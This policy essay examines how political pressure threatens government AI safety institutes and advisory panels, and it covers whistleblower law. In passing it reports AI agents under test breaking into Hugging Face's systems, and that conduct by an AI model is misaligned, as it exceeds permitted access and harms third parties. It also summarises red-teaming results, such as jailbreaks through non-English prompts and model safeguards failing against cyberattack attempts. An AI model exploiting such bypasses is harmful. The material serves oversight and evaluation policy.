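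These rules do little if officials can remove the people who apply them. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. The agency also fired its executive director for operations and promoted King to the post. Under the 2023 directive, the executive director decides most appeals from dissenting engineers.

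The same directive bars employees on certain limited appointments from filing a differing opinion because of the "confidential, policy making, policy determining, or policy advocating nature" of their posts. Those words closely match the White House's description of the jobs it made at-will in June 2026. If the NRC extended the exclusion to at-will scientists, the employees who are easiest to fire would also lose their formal way to object.

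## How exposed are government AI testing bodies to political retaliation?

Little would stop a government that wanted to punish an AI safety institute for a finding. A company can't run a nuclear reactor in the United States without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission, so it has to answer the agency's engineers. AI safety institutes have no such power over the companies whose models they test and mostly rely on voluntary agreements. In the United States, officials can also replace the institute's director or stop its reports without changing any law, and in 2026 they did both. There is no public evidence that they were punishing the institute for a finding, or that its testers have since softened their results.

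### What the testers do

The British and American institutes both date from November 2023. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British institute tests models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and checks how easily users can get round their safeguards. In some tests, a model answers questions and another AI model marks the answers. In others, the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden "flag". Experts also probe models by hand, and some studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only a search engine.

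The testers start with automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, they spend one or two weeks looking more closely, and if those findings are also worrying, they spend several weeks working with outside experts. Companies often want to release a model soon, so the testers may not have that long.

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves 3 of 20 hacking problems when the testers just ask it to, and 9 when they give it better tools and several attempts. A tester who fears an unwelcome result could skip the second round and truthfully report that the model solved 3. Even testers with nothing to fear can miss what a model can do. UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure the most a determined user could get out of a model. It also thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a model as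 safe. An official who reads an evaluation therefore relies on the testers' judgement, much as the director in the earlier examples relies on his dam engineers.

### From safety to innovation

The US institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that lost and regained its director over the battery additive AD-X2. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements let the government test models before and after their release.

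Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in February 2025 amid fears of layoffs at NIST, according to Fortune (2025). In June, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that the old standards would no longer limit innovators.

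An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and the renaming did not penalise anyone for a finding. But it showed staff what the secretary thought, which is what a yes-man needs to know in Prendergast's model. CAISI still went on testing, and that September it published an evaluation that reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although a finding against a Chinese company was unlikely to annoy the administration.

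### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He lost the job after four days. The department said Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided to "move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was removed because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the administration had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

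If the Post is right, Burns was removed because of his ties to Anthropic. He had not published a finding as director, and the Pentagon's quarrel was with his former employer. There is a reasonable argument for caution about appointing a former Anthropic employee, because the director of CAISI oversees tests of the company's models. But CAISI also tests OpenAI's models, and Burns's time at OpenAI does not seem to have troubled anyone. The difference might be that his job at Anthropic was more recent, or that the administration dislikes the company.

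The removal could still affect the advice CAISI gives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that testers were hard to recruit because they could earn much more at private companies, and that he wanted skilled people to come for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Many people with the right skills work for a handful of AI companies. If working for the wrong one can end an appointment within a week, some of them won't apply. Staff already at CAISI might also wonder how a favourable report on Anthropic would look.

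### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

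The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because a report that ranks models by hacking skill could help a criminal choose one. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which suggests rivalry between agencies may also have played a part.

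Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the security concerns but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that publishing helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI still published some assessments despite the halt. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests.

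The security argument would seem to rule out that kind of detail. Officials may have thought secrecy was pointless for models that anyone could soon download, or they may have been less concerned about exposing the weaknesses of Chinese products. If the second explanation is right, the public will hear about dangerous Chinese models but not about dangerous American ones, even if every report CAISI publishes is accurate.

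In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026). The administration had told CAISI in its AI plan to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". Fear of the administration is therefore a poor explanation for the omission, although officials may have changed their minds about making the results public.

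### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months in the job. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department did not mention this when it announced Fall as "the next Director" in April. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him. Because the reason is unknown, his departure can't be counted as retaliation.

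The department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over in the meantime, and in November he was still doing both jobs. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the US AI testing centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News,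 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Critics of the arrangement worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios gave them some reason for hope when he told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Influence also matters because a candid evaluation does no good if nobody with power reads it, but access to the president did not protect Nixon's science advisers once they had annoyed him.

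None of these events fits the definition of retaliation on the evidence so far:

| Event | Official account | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Old standards were limiting innovators | A change of policy |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | The department chose someone else | Reportedly removal over affiliation |
| Publication halt, June 2026 | Many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda | A limit on duty speech, with no known penalty for a finding |
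| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | The post was always temporary | Unknown |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Better coordination | A reorganisation that puts testers closer to political officials |

### Has fear changed an evaluation?

Nobody has publicly shown that CAISI altered or withheld an evaluation because its staff were afraid. The June halt was an order, and testers who obey an order not to publish may still tell officials everything they found.

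The closest case involves another NIST programme. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Users could get instructions for joining terrorist groups from Meta's Llama model by asking in Russian or Gujarati. The researchers' report never came out, as a participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which pointed to the date, January 2025, as a hint at the reason. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

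If those sources are right, NIST officials held the report back because they guessed that the new president would dislike it. He had not yet punished anyone, so this would be self-censorship without a chilling effect. The officials may have guessed wrong, since the administration's AI plan later called for the same kind of testing. But the sources were anonymous, and one former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. The researchers seem to have been candid, since they wrote the report that NIST held back.

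A small piece of evidence also suggests that CAISI's testers stayed candid in 2026. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both its earlier and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Praise for the earlier safeguards would have been awkward for the department, which employs the testers and had just acted as if those safeguards were not enough. It would also have helped a company the administration disliked. However, Anthropic had an interest in describing the tests favourably, and readers could not check its description against a published report.

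The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked not to be named, to protect people still at the centre from repercussions. They evidently thought staff might face punishment over a critical news story, which is some evidence of fear. But a tester who is afraid of talking to reporters can still write blunt reports for officials. Those reports would be duty speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

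### The British institute

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the US dropped "safety" from the name of its counterpart. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, which would put the British budget at roughly $80 million.

UK AISI has also kept publishing. In July 2026, while CAISI's reports were supposed to be on hold, it released results on the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI also published on Chinese models that month, so the contrast between the institutes is smaller than it looks. A better comparison would count how many evaluations of unreleased American models each institute completed and how many it made public.

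How well a British tester is protected from dismissal depends on the tester's contract and on whether ministers can reorganise the institute as easily as US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one. A larger budget and more regular reports don't add to that protection.

The British institute can also protect the quality of American advice by giving a second opinion. Its testers answer to British ministers and have less to fear from the White House, so they are unlikely to stay silent for the same reason as American testers. Both institutes examined GLM-5.2, so a reader could compare their findings. Joint reports such as the one on Kimi K3 are a weaker check, because the two teams have to agree on the text.

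### Where officials and companies could apply pressure

An official who dislikes a finding could retaliate against the director first. Burns's removal showed how quickly the government can change its mind about a director. During the long vacancy after Fall's departure, nobody's main job was to defend the testers. Raman could defend them, but he also has to protect the rest of NIST. Testers on short tours of duty can resign more easily because they have careers to return to, as the members of David Nutt's drugs council did. But unlike the council members, they may return to the companies whose models they have been testing, which gives them a reason to soften any criticism of those companies.

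Congress and the White House can reward or punish the centre less visibly through its budget. So far its funding looks more like neglect than punishment, because it received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, and he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. If the money came through White House support instead, the centre would have more to lose by disappointing the White House.

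Officials who control publication can hide a finding without punishing the person who made it. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing new models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. CAISI also removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Quartz (2026). If outsiders don't know which models the centre is supposed to test and see no report on a model, they can't tell whether the centre found no problems, officials withheld the result, or the test never took place.

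Developers can also put pressure on testers by refusing them access to models. Under the June order, developers are invited, but not required, to give the government their models up to 30 days before release. A tester who embarrasses a company may see its next model later, or not at all. The tester's problem is close to that of the honest adviser in Morris's model, who holds back a warning now to keep her influence over a later decision. Companies have not obviously used this power, and OpenAI publicly asked the government to strengthen CAISI a week before the reported halt. The government can also retaliate against companies that refuse its requests. It labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company turned down the Pentagon, so a company may agree to testing partly to stay on good terms with officials.

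Tests of open-weight models avoid much of this political pressure. Anyone can download such a model and test it without the developer's permission, so a government tester who played down its danger would run a real risk of being exposed when a university repeated the tests. When an American model is unreleased, its developer and others with special access may be the only ones able to contradict the testers.

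## How should AI safety institutes and AI advisory panels protect candor?

Suppose a government's AI safety institute is testing a new model from a domestic company. The company plans to release the model on Friday, and the minister in charge of the institute has already praised the launch in a speech. On the Saturday before, an evaluator asks the model to break into a simulated water utility, and it succeeds in one of 20 attempts. When she gives it better tools, it succeeds in eight of 20. The institute's rules largely determine whether the minister hears about these results by Friday.

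### A weakly protected institute

At a weakly protected institute, the minister can dismiss the director at any time, and the director can dismiss the evaluator. The ministry sets the budget every year, and the institute needs the ministry's approval to publish anything.

The evaluator writes in a memo that the model can break into a water utility. The director, who has heard the minister's speech, changes this to "shows elevated capability in some configurations" and asks for two more weeks of tests. A careful scientist with no fear of the minister might ask for the same tests. The official who briefs the minister shortens the finding to "no conclusive evidence of new risk". The model comes out on Friday, and the ministry never approves a report.

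Nobody has punished or threatened anyone, so there is no retaliation for a court to find. But three people each had a chance to weaken the finding. If each of them passes on the full result 70% of the time, whatever the others do, the minister hears it about a third of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If the institute protects only the evaluator, and she then always reports everything, the figure rises to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why job security for evaluators does little good if the people above them are still afraid.

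### Protecting the people and the findings

A fixed term, with removal only for causes such as misconduct or neglect, makes the director less afraid of losing the post over one report. It also prevents an official from replacing every critic at once, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. The drawback is that the government must keep a mediocre director until the term ends. Someone other than the minister should judge whether the cause for removal is genuine, much as a separate board must approve the dismissal of Voice of America's director. Short renewable terms offer less protection, because a director who wants a second term still has to please whoever grants it.

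In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* limits Congress's power to stop the president from dismissing officials at will. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress probably can't protect the members of a commission that issues rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. An institute that only runs voluntary tests does none of these things, so Congress would have a better case for protecting its director. Congress may therefore have to choose between an institute that can block a model's release and one whose leaders the president can't dismiss at will.

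Procedural rules may be legally safer. The Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned the general rules Congress sets for how agencies do their work. Requirements to publish findings and respond to them in writing resemble such rules, although no court has considered them for an AI institute.

A right to publish helps when officials hide a finding without punishing anyone, as the ministry did in the example. There are good reasons to allow an exception to this right. A description of how the model attacked the water utility could help a criminal do the same, and companies won't share confidential details with testers who might publish them. Often the institute can publish the score and leave out the method. But if anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it, criminals can use even the score to choose which model to use, so a longer period of secrecy may be justified.

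The minister who praised the launch shouldn't decide what counts as a security risk. A reviewer from outside the ministry could decide instead, under a rule that the institute must at least announce that it tested the model and is withholding a result. Otherwise people may take its silence as reassurance, as with the dams whose inspectors were afraid to give warnings. Outside review only partly solves the problem if the reviewer answers to the same president or prime minister as the minister does.

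A group may also agree on vague wording to avoid an argument, a problem that signed minority opinions address. Henry Smyth's dissent in the Oppenheimer case, for example, let readers check the majority's claims against a rival account of the evidence. But officials can use the signatures to identify whom to punish. A panel could let members choose between signing a dissent and having the report record only how many disagreed.

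Experts who think nobody is listening may stop objecting, as several of the engineers in the shuttle and Starliner disputes did. Requiring officials to answer findings in writing gives experts a reason to continue and prevents a minister from later claiming ignorance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gives dissenters written reasons. Such answers take officials' time, and they can be empty unless outsiders can read them.

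Protected funding matters because a government can punish a whole institute by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone. JASON survived the loss of two sponsors because other parts of the government were willing to pay. An AI safety institute could also have several funders, or a budget fixed for several years. But an institute that does poor work might then keep its money too.

It is harder for an official to fill a panel with allies when more than one authority appoints its members. For example, a legislature, a scientific academy and a minister could each choose a third. Appointments would take longer, and each of the three might choose people for their loyalty, but the minister would no longer control the majority.

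### The same week at a strongly protected institute

Now suppose the evaluator works at an institute with all of these protections. Its rules require a second round of tests whenever a model breaks into the simulated utility even once, so she doesn't have to decide whether to look further. She enters the result in a dated log on Saturday night. The director, the minister's office and a legislative committee can all read it, so the finding no longer has to pass through the director and the briefing official.

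On Sunday a colleague repeats the test and gets seven successes in 20. Another colleague thinks the simulated utility is easier to attack than a real one, and signs a minority opinion explaining why. The director sends both views to the minister on Monday, and the minister has until Thursday to reply.

The minister still wants the launch to go ahead. She writes that the company has agreed to block the attack, that water utilities have received a warning, and that she finds the minority opinion persuasive. The model comes out on Friday. A month later, the institute publishes the scores, both opinions and the minister's reply, after an outside reviewer has removed the details of the attack.

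Because of the protections, the minister had the evidence when she made her decision, and voters can judge her for it. The protections weren't meant to stop the release, and they didn't. If the evaluator turns out to be wrong, the record will show that too.

Deadlines this short would be hard to keep. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new, faster process would have been too slow here. The institute also could not make the company hand over its next model unless the law required it.

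### Three AI panels compared

Advisory panels usually have more time than testers do. Three prominent AI panels have quite different rules:

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 experts | 40 experts | More than 100 expert contributors, led by a chair |
| Appointment | By the European Commission, after an open call | By the General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and international bodies nominate a separate advisory panel |
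| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years | A new edition for each report |
| Removal | For breaking rules on independence or confidentiality, among other listed grounds | The founding resolution has no rule | Governments can presumably replace their nominees |
| Dissent | Formal alerts need a majority | "Broad consensus" | The report can note dissenting views |

The EU panel has the clearest rules on removal. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider and requires them to declare their interests and protect confidential information. The Commission may dismiss a member who breaks these rules, but disagreeing with the Commission is not a listed ground for dismissal. Members also "neither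 seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The Commission could still penalise a critic in less obvious ways. It doesn't have to renew anyone's term. It also decides, after consulting the panel's chair, which members carry out each task, and it pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but without pay. A member who annoyed the Commission could keep the seat but stop getting paid work.

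The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, but at least 31 of the 60 members have to agree. Asking the Commission to demand information from the company takes the support of only 20 members, a third of the panel. If the AI Office finds such a request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give its reasons. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert is the more serious warning. The AI Office also has two weeks to process an alert, so it might not answer one issued a few days before a release until the model is out.

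The Commission's regulation has no rule on minority opinions. The panel could add one to its own rules of procedure, but only with the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions, except where that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". This arrangement is a useful precedent for publishing advice, but it does not have an outsider decide on the exceptions.

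The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more freedom over what it writes than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to its *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) divides control over appointments between the Secretary-General and the Assembly and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so no single government can choose the panel.

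The resolution has no rules on removing members or on how they should record disagreement. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on more detailed principles, which left the panel to write its own procedures. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

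In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the UN panel described the contents as a "broad consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members who object to a finding are therefore not bound by it, but readers can't tell who objected, to what, or why. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this approach for smoothing over disagreement and asked the panel to explain how it handles minority positions. Dignum was not hostile to the idea of a panel, having served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

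Tucker and colleagues also worried about the panel's funding. Its funders include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund, but the panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues suggested pooling contributions so that no donor could link its support to a particular finding. The General Assembly can also review the panel's mandate in 2027, which may be a larger threat. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, but they would offer little protection if the Assembly closed the panel before then.

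So far the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been willing to criticise a powerful company. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident in September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This is good evidence that the panel can speak bluntly and quickly, though it was criticising a company and not one of the governments that will decide its future.

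About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, each nominated a representative to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the report can note dissenting views where differences persist.

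The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the report's secretariat sits inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair. The secretariat provides only operational support, but Britain could make the report much harder to produce by withdrawing that support. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so if the two reach the same conclusion, a minister should not count it as two fully independent opinions.

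### Why company insiders matter

Even a well-protected institute sees only what a company shows it. The company's staff may know that it gave the institute an older version of the model, or that an internal test went badly. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks. Protecting them gives the government another way to learn about dangers that the institute missed or its director played down.

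In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would bar them indefinitely from criticising the company, even over publicly known facts. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

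The case shows how a penalty can discourage dissent even if a company never imposes it. Few people can risk $2 million on how a court will interpret a contract. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

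California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, protects some employees who report a danger even when their employer has broken no law. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that learns its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, then releases the model. An employee who reported this might not be protected, because the damage is well below California's threshold, unless the attacks also put many lives at risk.

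The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, the same phrase that the whistleblower law for federal employees uses for public health and safety. Employees could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. If their employer retaliated, they could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. They would only have to show that their report contributed to the retaliation. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

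Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. One is that it protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee may have to prove both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. With it in place, the company in Bullock and Arnold's example could argue that its weak safeguards were a response.

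They also want the bill to mention equity. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of it is equity. If a court left out equity, it would put lost pay at roughly $240,000 to $310,000 a year. Doubling that would about equal the engineer's actual loss, leaving little extra to deter the company.

The case for keeping the bill narrow is reasonable. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand valuable secrets to competitors, and they approve of the bill's limit on who may receive a report. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, unless the information is classified. When officials favour a release, a regulator may be a poor place to report a danger, but Congress could still receive the report.

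### Testers whom the company doesn't employ

Grassley's bill covers a company's employees and independent contractors, but many AI companies also let outside organisations test their models. A researcher at one of these organisations might discover that an AI company has hidden bad results from a regulator. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect her if the company retaliated, because she works for the testing organisation and has no contract of her own with the company.

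An AI company can't fire an outside evaluator, but it can cut off her organisation's access to its models. Her employer may then no longer need her, or may warn her colleagues to be more careful. Gitau and colleagues propose extending whistleblower protection to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This has precedent in the law that protects employees of federal contractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended the whistleblower protections of a corporate fraud law to employees of public companies' contractors. Independent researchers who probe a model without an agreement would still be unprotected.

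Another way to protect outside testers is to stop companies from choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private AI auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that chose to take part would pay fees to fund the system.

Suppose an audit is worth $1 million, and a company hires the same auditor again 90% of the time after a kind report but only 40% of the time after a harsh one. The auditor then expects to lose half a million dollars by being harsh:

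(0.9 − 0.4) × $1 million = $500,000

If the clearinghouse instead assigns the next audit at random among ten accredited firms, the last auditor has a 10% chance of getting it, however harsh its report was. The auditor may still want to please whoever controls accreditation. And because the fees are voluntary, a company that dislikes its results could leave and stop paying.

The federation's proposal cites *Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private auditors, since the decision makes independent federal agencies harder to maintain. But deciding which private firms may work as auditors looks like the kind of power the Court wants the president to control. If so, the president could dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders, which could lead the clearinghouse to favour lenient auditors.

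Jay Obernolte's more modest bill would put CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise its funding from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre without going to Congress. That would protect it from the fate of Nixon's science advisers, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the amount and to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both until the right numbers were clearer.

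The provisions that Roll Call describes would not protect the centre's director from dismissal or stop officials from withholding its reports. Congress could require the reports to be published, with a narrow security exception, at little cost. That requirement would do more than extra funding to prevent another halt like the one officials reportedly ordered in June 2026.

### The price of independence

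Experts whom officials can't dismiss may still serve someone else's interests. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. They may know things about AI that professors don't, but their employers have a stake in the findings. A longer term would protect these members from governments but wouldn't make them less dependent on their companies. The EU's ban on members who work for AI providers addresses that dependence better, although it also excludes some of the people who know the newest models best.

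Independent experts can also make honest mistakes. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about companies assessing their own models, but then relied heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. If that evidence is misleading, all 40 members could agree on the same mistake. Dismissing them would not correct the mistake unless the official already knew the right answer. Publishing methods and data would help more, because outsiders could repeat the analysis.

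Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages an expert body's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed giving the UN panel a council of 40 member states alongside a smaller committee of technical experts. Governments might have paid more attention to a panel they helped to run, but would also have had more chances to soften its conclusions.

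An institute can reduce this conflict by letting the minister choose who advises her on how to respond to test results, but not who runs the tests. To count how often a model breaks into a water utility, the evaluator in the example needs access to the model, but not the minister's confidence. The evaluator also needs a way to report the number whether or not the minister likes it.
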